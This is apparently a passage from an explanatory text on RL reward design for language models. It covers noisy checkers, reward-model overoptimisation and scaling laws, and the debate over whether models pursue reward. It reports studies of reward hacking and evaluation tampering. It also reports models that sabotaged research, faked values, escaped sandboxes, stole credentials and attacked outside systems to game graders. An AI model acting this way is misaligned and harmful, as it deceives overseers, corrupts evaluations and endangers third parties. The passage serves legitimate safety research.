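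Current training recipes use several of these sources. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used the formula

$$r = r_{\text{reasoning}} + r_{\text{general}} + r_{\text{language}}$$

The first term, for reasoning problems, is the sum of the accuracy and format rewards. The second, for other prompts, adds a format reward to a score from either the helpfulness or the safety model. The helpfulness model's score covered only the final reply, while the safety model's also covered the reasoning. The third term, the share of words in the target language, applies to every prompt. If the accuracy and format rewards are each worth 1, a correct, well-formatted solution with 60% of its words in the target language earns 2.6. A wrong but well-formatted solution entirely in that language earns 2.0, so correctness matters more than language. DeepSeek used preference scores in only the last 400 of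 the stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

NVIDIA reports that it trained Nemotron 3 Super with 21 verifiers and 37 datasets, which produced about 1.2 million attempts at tasks. NVIDIA's guide uses "verifier" for tests and simulators, but also for reward models and AI judges. It recommends starting with a single reward of 1 or 0 and adding others only if they measure real progress. For a coding agent, it suggests 0.1 for choosing the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing some of the tests, 1.0 for completing the task and −1.0 for an unsafe action. If these add up, an agent that earns all four positive rewards but takes one unsafe action gets 0.6, the same as an agent that safely earns only the first three. The guide also advises developers to score 50 to 100 outputs before training and to correct the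 reward wherever they disagree with it.

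## What happens when the reward is wrong

Every source of reward makes mistakes, and the harm these mistakes do depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes an early example in which an agent in a racing video game earned a high score without completing the course.

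### Random errors

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of correct ones, and nothing else about an output affects its mistakes. If a share $p$ of the outputs is correct, the average reward is

$$0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.7\,p$$

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time then appears to succeed 45% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 52% of the time. The better policy still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. The measured success rate is 0.1 plus 0.7 times the true rate. The 0.1 is the same for every output, so it does not affect the expected update. The 0.7 is 1 minus the two error rates. If this factor is positive, training moves in the right direction, only more slowly. If it is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness,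 and if it is negative, the reward favours wrong answers.

A policy can improve even when many of its rewards are wrong at random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%, which the formula does not predict. In a programming experiment where the factor was 0.3, false acceptances lowered the score more than false rejections did. The policy scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

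A KL penalty can turn this delay into a permanent loss. Shrinking all reward differences to 70% of their original size has the same effect as strengthening the penalty, so the policy stays closer to its starting point no matter how long training lasts.

### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

The calculation fails if the errors depend on something the policy can write. Suppose a checker accepts every output that contains a certain phrase, and 1% of the policy's outputs contain it. An audit of 1,000 wrong outputs would find about ten false acceptances, so the checker would look reliable. But outputs with the phrase always earn a reward of 1, so training makes the phrase more common, and once every output contains it, the checker accepts every wrong answer.

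*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes experiments with checkers that had deliberate faults of this kind. The main results come from arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", the policy ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When it accepted any output that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. This fault may have done less damage because an answer can open with "Certainly" and still be correct.

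A fault that works only some of the time is much less harmful. Suppose outputs with the phrase are always wrong, while the policy's other outputs are correct 60% of the time and so earn an average reward of 0.6. If the checker always accepts the phrase, using it earns 1. If the checker accepts it half the time, using it earns an average of 0.5, which is less than the policy gets by trying to answer correctly. If the checker accepts it 80% of the time, the phrase earns more reward at first, but not once the policy's other outputs are correct more than 80% of the time. The experiments with "python" followed this pattern. At 50% acceptance, the policy did not exploit the fault. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and a Qwen model that had been getting worse began to recover after about 100 steps.

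Some reward errors follow a pattern that the policy cannot exploit. For example, if the reference answer to one question is wrong, the policy cannot make other reference answers wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a study that replaced correct references with a model's own answers that were meant to be wrong. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. About 16% of the replacements were actually correct, so the true error rates were somewhat lower than these percentages.

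### Overoptimisation of a reward model

A reward model's errors depend on the text it scores, so a policy can learn to exploit them. Measuring the damage with human judgments would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of replies to train smaller reward models, called proxies, then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

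They used two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks one, without any change to the policy's parameters. The KL divergence from the original model is then $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The other method was reinforcement learning by PPO, without a KL penalty. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

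Roughly, the constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. Both constants differ between the methods, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of a KL penalty.

In a made-up example where best-of-$n$ has $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.25, quality peaks at $d$ = 2, with a gain of 1. This is a KL divergence of 4, or about 148 replies. At $d$ = 4 the gain is zero, and beyond that the chosen replies are worse than the original model's. If reinforcement learning has $\alpha$ = 0.6 and $\beta$ = 0.25, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 16, with a gain of 1.01, and returns to its starting level at about 122. In the real experiments, too, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it.

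Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and improved less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

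The fall in quality requires errors in the proxy that grow as replies become more unusual. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise alone would make the gain in quality smaller but never negative. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better.

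The experiments by Gao and colleagues also left out any harm that arises when raters' labels don't reflect what they want, because the gold model had no intentions beyond its labels. They add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that stronger ones might not follow the same pattern.

### Later scaling laws

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, such as DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the decline remains uncertain.

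Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among outputs, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all outputs that could answer a given prompt. If $p$ = 1 and $K$ is large, using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raises the limit by only 40%, from about 3.6 to 5.0 standard deviations. The formula also implies that allowing $K$ to exceed $\log(pM)$ adds risk without adding possible gain.

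Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, barely more than the 99.0% explained by $\log M$. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiments either picked the best of up to 8,192 existing replies or reweighted them, so they do not show that the rule holds for reinforcement learning or for human preferences.

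### Why a KL penalty may not protect quality

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail to protect quality when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

Suppose a policy copies the starting model except that, with probability $a$, it writes one of a few outputs with huge errors in their favour. If the starting model wrote these outputs with a much smaller probability $q$, the KL divergence is about

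$$a \log\frac{a}{q}$$

Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. The starting model produces errors above 1,000 once in a million outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, and its KL divergence is about 0.01 × log(10,000) = 0.09. If the errors are above a million, producing them once in 100,000 outputs gives the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0002. The policy can thus reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence. The rest of its outputs are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes.

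This does not work when large errors are exponentially rare. If the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of outputs requires a KL divergence of about 10, and larger errors require no less. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of quality.

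The proof shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, not that training will find them. A reward with an upper limit, such as one that is always 0 or 1, rules out this failure, though a policy can still exploit a faulty checker. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They searched for text with extreme scores, but the best text they found was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, and real errors are probably not independent of quality.

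### Cheap and expensive AI judges

A more accurate judge costs more, so developers need to know how much accuracy training requires. Plesner and colleagues screened 52 language models as judges of medical replies and chose 12. They used these judges to grade replies against rubrics while training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions. They also trained the largest model on legal and financial questions. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 served as reference judges, which scored the trained policies and provided verdicts for comparison with those of the 12 judges. The table shows some results on hard medical questions. F1 measures agreement with the reference judges, and a dash means no completed run was available.

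| Judge used in training | F1 | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Agreement helped identify very weak judges but did not reliably identify the best one. One reason may be that F1 counts every verdict equally, whereas the rubric gives criteria different weights and GRPO compares only outputs for the same prompt. If a judge wrongly passes the same criterion for every output in a group, the mistake doesn't change the advantages.

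Plesner and colleagues compared two low-cost choices of judge for the 8B policy across all three subjects. With Gemma 4 26B, scores averaged 1.0 point out of 100 below those from the best judge for each test, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the reference judges. The other choice was the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, or the cheapest of all if none reached 80%. With this choice, scores averaged 2.7 points below the best, and grading cost 99.7% less. On the mixed set of hard and easier medical questions, however, the score was 6.2 points below the best, and the policy achieved only 46% of the possible improvement.

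Some weak judges left the policy worse than it was before training. With LFM2 24B as judge, the smallest policy's average reply shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Qwen3 8B had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B, but training with it as judge also failed for all three policy sizes, for reasons Plesner and colleagues do not know.

The title *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* is stronger than the evidence. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well the policies trained with it performed, so the study does not show that a developer could have picked it in advance. They tested only Qwen3 policies and one GRPO setup, did not run controlled repeats to measure how much results vary by chance, and did not train a policy with any of the reference judges. They measured judge agreement on fixed replies, not on each policy's new ones, and did not test specifically for reward hacking. On legal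 and financial questions, replies grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit under every judge, which could reflect useful detail or padding.

### Gains from random rewards

Some policies improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on the 500 competition problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on a newer test, AIME 2025.

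This is surprising because a random reward has the same average for every output, so the expected update should be zero, as it is with a constant reward. Researchers have offered several explanations.

One proposed explanation for the gains under random rewards is clipping, the cap that PPO and GRPO place on changes in a token's probability. If the cap is 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the cap applies, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping can therefore favour what the policy already tends to write. Qwen already tended to solve some problems in the style of computer code, which often worked. Other researchers calculate that this bias is too small to explain the gains and suggest the strength of the starting model as an explanation instead. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how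 varied the outputs are.

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each of the 500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that researchers have observed contamination only in test sets such as this one, but the largest gains appeared on those test sets. If Qwen had memorised the answers, its low accuracy before training also needs explaining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards switches the model to a shortcut that recalls memorised answers.

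Newer results show the same effect outside Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards and replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The model could not have learned mathematics from these prompts, so training must have made existing abilities or memories easier to use. The cause remains disputed, but the results show that a rising score does not prove that the reward was informative. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing every new reward with a random one, on several families of models and on tests newer than those models.

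### How policies exploit each source

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that all sources of reward reduce a complex goal to a simple score, so very different outputs can earn the same reward. For example, a valid proof and an invented argument can earn the same reward if they reach the same final answer. The table gives a documented case for each source.

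| Source of reward | What happened | What the reward did not measure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | A robot hand only appeared to grasp a ball | Whether it held the ball | Gao and colleagues |
| Reward model | Answers became very long even when people wanted short ones | Whether the extra text helped | Gao and colleagues |
| Classifier | A policy wrote gibberish that counted as positive | Whether the text made sense | Ziegler and colleagues |
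| Process reward model | 43% of the gain in reward vanished when researchers rephrased the outputs | Whether the steps were valid | Gupta and Joshi |
| Program | Models listed the expected labels instead of finding the rule behind them, on up to 74% of hard logic tasks | Whether the rule was general | Gupta and Joshi |
| AI judge | 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:" | Whether there was an answer | Gupta and Joshi |
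| The policy's own majority vote | Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose | Whether the common answer was right | Gupta and Joshi |

A policy that can edit files may also change the checker. In one experiment with the small model Phi-4-mini, the policy eventually tampered with the evaluation in 99.9% of attempts, and only 1.2% of its programs were correct. Early tampering failed and became less common, but later tampering succeeded. Tampering arose most readily when the policy had little chance of earning the reward without it.

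### Countermeasures

The most direct remedy is to fix the check. Gupta and Joshi report that closing loopholes in graders for tool-using agents reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. Developers can also train an AI judge to reject the phrases that fool it. In one study, this cut the average number of false approvals during training from 655 to 42 and prevented collapse. However, a new search found phrases that still fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. Higher accuracy alone may add little. One answer checker was far more accurate than a standard program, but using it as the reward raised results by only 0.8 points.

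Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges each wrongly approve 10% of bad outputs, all three will approve 0.1% of them when their mistakes are independent, but 10% when they all make the same mistakes. Methods that adjust for shared mistakes worked well in one study but closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges in another. Neither study used these methods in reinforcement learning.

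Early stopping ends training before quality falls. To decide when to stop, developers need a measure other than the reward, because the training reward keeps rising after results on other tests have peaked, according to Lambert's course notes for the RLHF Book (*Lecture 9*). Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping, because it did not improve quality at any given KL divergence. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings.

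Fresh labels let developers correct a reward model as the policy changes. Suppose they divide a run into $k$ equal parts and retrain the reward model before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances $d$ add up, the formula for reinforcement learning gives

$$R(d) = k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\,d\log k$$

With $\beta$ = 0.25 and $d$ = 4, four parts add about 1.4 to the final quality. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large $k$, because otherwise the gains would be unlimited.

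A trusted checker can also take over for some training steps, but it may have to do so often. In the experiments with deliberate faults, using an accurate checker every tenth step was enough when the fault only limited progress. Preventing a full collapse required using one every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the words that triggered the fault.

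## Whether the trained model pursues the reward

Training by reward makes some outputs more likely than others, but it does not determine why the trained model writes them. A model that writes correct programs may have learned good programming habits, or it may work out what its grader will accept and write that. The two behave the same while the grader accepts only correct programs, but differ once the grader makes mistakes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second disposition reward-seeking, meaning that the model acts on what it believes its grader rewards.

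### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained model aims at. His argument has four main steps:

1. In policy-gradient training, the reward only sets how strongly an update reinforces the computation that produced an output.
2. An update mostly reinforces computation that actually took place.
3. While a model does a task, most of that computation concerns the task and little or none concerns the reward.
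4. Training therefore mainly strengthens habits and aims related to the task, and the model need not represent reward at all.

In Turner's example, a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network processes information about trash and cans, so the updates strengthen that processing. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button. If it now aims to put trash away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would change that aim.

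Turner argues that selecting models that earn a lot of reward need not produce models that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the room, training also favours models that head for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly pursue other things.

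Turner wrote about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, a family that includes GRPO, although some critics say the argument covers only a narrow and outdated class of agents. Another reply is that the training algorithm does optimise expected reward, but what the policy aims for has to be determined by experiment. This is compatible with most of Turner's claims.

The third step is the weakest for language models, as Turner later acknowledged. These models have read about reinforcement learning before it starts, so they can think about reward from the first update, and training can reinforce those thoughts. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably chooses a higher reward over finishing its task and interferes with the reward itself to get it. By "reliably" he means making that choice more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

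### Reward as a goal

Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Joe Carlsmith in 2023 described how a model could come to aim at reward. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable model can know that it is in training and work out what its graders reward.
2. Developers train it on many kinds of task, and aiming at reward does well on all of them.
3. Graders make mistakes. When they do, a model that aims at reward can earn more than one that does the task as intended.
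4. If the model sometimes reasons about how to earn reward, training will therefore strengthen that reasoning.

The model might value reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from changing its other aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several related motives that would lead a model to do well in training. A model that aims to stay in use, for example, also has a reason to satisfy its graders. The essay adds that it is far from certain that any of these motives will arise.

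Both sides accept that an update strengthens whatever led to a rewarded output. They disagree about how often a model reasons about reward early in training, and how much more reward it earns by doing so. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* accounts for both factors. In this model, a pattern of thought gains influence when it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen that pattern, but the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was at the start.

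The two views make different predictions for a model whose grader can be fooled:

| Situation | If reward mainly built habits | If the model aims at reward |
|---|---|---|
| The grader has a flaw that earned reward in training | The model exploits it | The model exploits it |
| The flaw is of a new kind | The model does the task, unless an old trick happens to fit | The model looks for the flaw and exploits it |
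| The model comes to believe that the grader wants something else | Its behaviour changes little | Its behaviour follows the new belief |
| There is no grader | Good and bad habits both continue | It has no reason to cheat |

Ordinary reward hacking doesn't show whether a model pursues reward, because a model that copies expected answers into its program may be reasoning about the grader or repeating a trick that worked before. Turner also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model could rewrite its own reward function and did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This fits his view, though a model that rarely tampers with its reward function might still pursue reward in other ways.

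### Which traits a reward makes more common

Researchers have begun to calculate how training spreads a trait, whether the trait is a writing habit or a tendency to reason about graders. Let $z(y)$ be 1 if output $y$ has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose an update multiplies the probability of each output by $w(y)$, which averages 1. The change in how often the trait occurs is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,w(y)\,z(y) - \sum_y \pi(y)\,z(y) = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$$

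This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If 10% of a model's solutions mention the grader and receive an average reward of 0.8, and the rest average 0.5, the mean reward is 0.53. With $w$ equal to 1 plus the reward minus this mean, the share of solutions that mention the grader rises from 10% to 12.7%.

Training can reinforce a trait that occurs more often in higher-reward outputs, whether or not the trait causes the higher reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for reinforcement learning and finds that its estimates closely match how traits change in models trained with GRPO. A tendency to think about graders could therefore spread because it happens to occur in strong solutions, even if it does nothing to improve them.

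How quickly training strengthens a behaviour depends on how often the model already shows it, as well as on how much reward it earns. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour that occurs in a share $f$ of outputs with average advantage $\bar A$ gains log-weight of $\kappa\eta f\bar A$ per batch, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour in 1% of outputs with an advantage of 2 therefore gains $0.02\kappa\eta$, less than the $0.05\kappa\eta$ gained by one in 50% of outputs with an advantage of only 0.1. After fitting the constant on a single run, the researchers predicted the gains in separate parts of the reward across 318 runs, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The same approach predicted whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour. By this formula, a model that almost never reasons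 about its grader at the start will pick up the habit slowly, even if doing so earns a high reward.

Variety in training could make reward-seeking develop faster. Suppose a developer trains a model equally on 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind is reinforced in 1% of the training, while reasoning about the grader can be reinforced in all of it. Turner raised this possibility in 2022. *Physics of RL* analyzes it in a mathematical toy model and finds that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the tasks are varied enough. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the same reasoning helps with every task, and the toy model can't show whether that holds for real training.

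Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its authors, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several reinforcement learning systems. They aim to identify which pressures spread a harmful trait, so that developers can change those pressures instead of only suppressing the behaviour. Both sides make claims about what training strengthens, so such measurements could settle part of their disagreement.

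### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Bronson Schoen, who worked on the study, says elsewhere that models often reason about a literal grader and search for one.

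Such reasoning is suggestive, but a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed a model's beliefs directly. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks stating that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority wants ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on the reverse. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points.

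The design needs an authority that opposes the grader, because a model that has read many articles about graders and comprehensions might write more comprehensions simply because it has read about them so often, or because it assumes that users want them too. The model therefore had to choose between satisfying the grader and satisfying another authority, which was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European regulation.

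The team tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. Gaps between the other authorities stayed small, so the model had not simply become more obedient in general.

The same method affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task. Whether a late version of the model kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finished tasks. This belief had much less effect on an early version. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

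Two checks support the measurement. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The team also trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please.

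Fixed habits don't easily explain these results, because the task stayed the same while the model's belief about the grader changed. The results fit the prediction that a model aiming at reward will act on its beliefs about what earns it. They don't show that the model values reward for its own sake, a question Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open in their definition. Turner's stricter test also requires interference with the reward itself, which this experiment did not measure.

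The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for a training course, repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after training on checked answers. One small replication can't rule out the effect in other models. The amount or variety of reinforcement learning might explain the difference, as the toy model would suggest, but neither study isolated that cause.

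Anthropic's findings support the same conclusion as those on o3, though less directly. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Anthropic reported that a later model, Fable 5, increasingly tracked whether it could exploit a task for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour.

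### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. Researchers used invented documents or the prompt to tell a pretrained model about ways to exploit rewards, then trained it on some of the company's real programming tasks, where it learned to cheat. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* relays Anthropic's statement that other bad behaviour appeared at the same point in training. The model cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' values. It also tried to sabotage research, including the study's own code.

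A model that pursued only reward would have little reason to sabotage research unless it expected to be rewarded for it. The result fits Turner's view better, if we add that an update can strengthen a broad disposition as well as the particular trick that earned the reward. If a model cheats partly because it has a general tendency to break rules, rewarding the cheating may reinforce that tendency too.

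The researchers then wrote training prompts that presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that prompts strictly forbidding cheating increased the wider misbehaviour. A likely reason is that a model that cheats under a strict ban is also disobeying instructions, so rewarding the cheating reinforces the disobedience too.

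The reward for a successful trick doesn't depend on how the prompt describes it, so the reward alone can't explain why the two descriptions had such different results. This strongly supports Turner's claim that the computation a reward reinforces is what matters. The opposing view can explain part of the difference. Redwood Research suggests that inoculation lets a model with well-behaved motives get nearly as much reward as a reward-seeking model, since a model that follows instructions no longer loses reward by refusing to cheat.

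Anthropic also applied safety training with ordinary chat prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Both views can explain this. The training may have built good habits only for conversations, or the model may have learned which situations call for good behaviour.

### A model that cheated when it saw a grader

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on a larger scale at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew it could exploit. An environment is a set of tasks and the software that runs and grades them. The researchers called the trained model Hacker-Opus and intended it to approximate what ordinary training might produce if Anthropic had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

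Besides cheating on exercises, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment in simulated cybersecurity tests, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it did so after describing the target as real. In another, it carried out an attack after reading notes from an earlier agent that had considered one and stopped for ethical reasons. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The version it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack.

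Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when it could see no grader and misbehaviour offered no clear reward. According to Astral Codex Ten, it refused to help ordinary users plan terrorism and refused invitations to escape to the internet. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

These results are close to what the reward-seeking view predicts. The attacks involved long sequences of actions aimed at a high score, and the misbehaviour depended on whether there was a score to earn. Turner's view can explain the dependence on graders if training reinforced cheating only in situations that looked graded. It has more difficulty explaining elaborate attacks on new targets, unless training reinforced a habit as broad as "find any way to raise the score", which is hard to tell apart from a goal. The study comes close to the case Turner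 predicted would not occur, but Qi and colleagues deliberately selected exploitable environments, and showing that a model is willing to tamper is a weaker result than showing that it tampers in most trials.

Qi and colleagues also found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode. The study therefore gives less support to the most worrying version of the reward-seeking view, in which a model behaves well now to protect its aims for later. Such a model would have to look beyond the current episode. But the researchers caution that the absence of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because ordinary alignment tests barely revealed that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus.

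Astral Codex Ten also describes two explanations for why the misbehaviour stayed within graded tasks. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that quick habits, such as a sensational writing style, carry over to ordinary use, whereas plans made to reach a specific goal do not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says a model can break into an automatic checker but can only flatter a grader that applies looser criteria. He thinks models correctly treat people more like the second kind of grader. Both explanations combine habits with goals, and neither comes from a controlled experiment.

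The tests partly imitated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models, judged that those agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that rewarding cheating in training could plausibly contribute to such incidents, although reproducing similar behaviour in another company's model can't establish what caused the original incident.

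### Rewarding good traits

If rewarded cheating can spread into wider misbehaviour, rewarded honesty might spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They generated conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, to bring out 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier is real. The rubric rewards a reply that clearly withdraws the claim and invents no replacement.

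These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning data. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computing on only the usual data. On separate conversations testing seven of the traits, the new model scored 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406. The new model also did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations of alignment, safety and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

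To test whether the traits carried over to other topics, the team trained another model with the 5% drawn only from health conversations. It improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code. A third model, whose added data contained no health or science conversations, still improved on health evaluations. Direct overlap between the training topics and the tests therefore can't explain these gains.

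Turner's view explains this because reward can strengthen a general tendency, such as admitting uncertainty, which then appears in other settings. But the shared tendency may be modest. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.107, although the trait score correlated more strongly with them, at 0.25.

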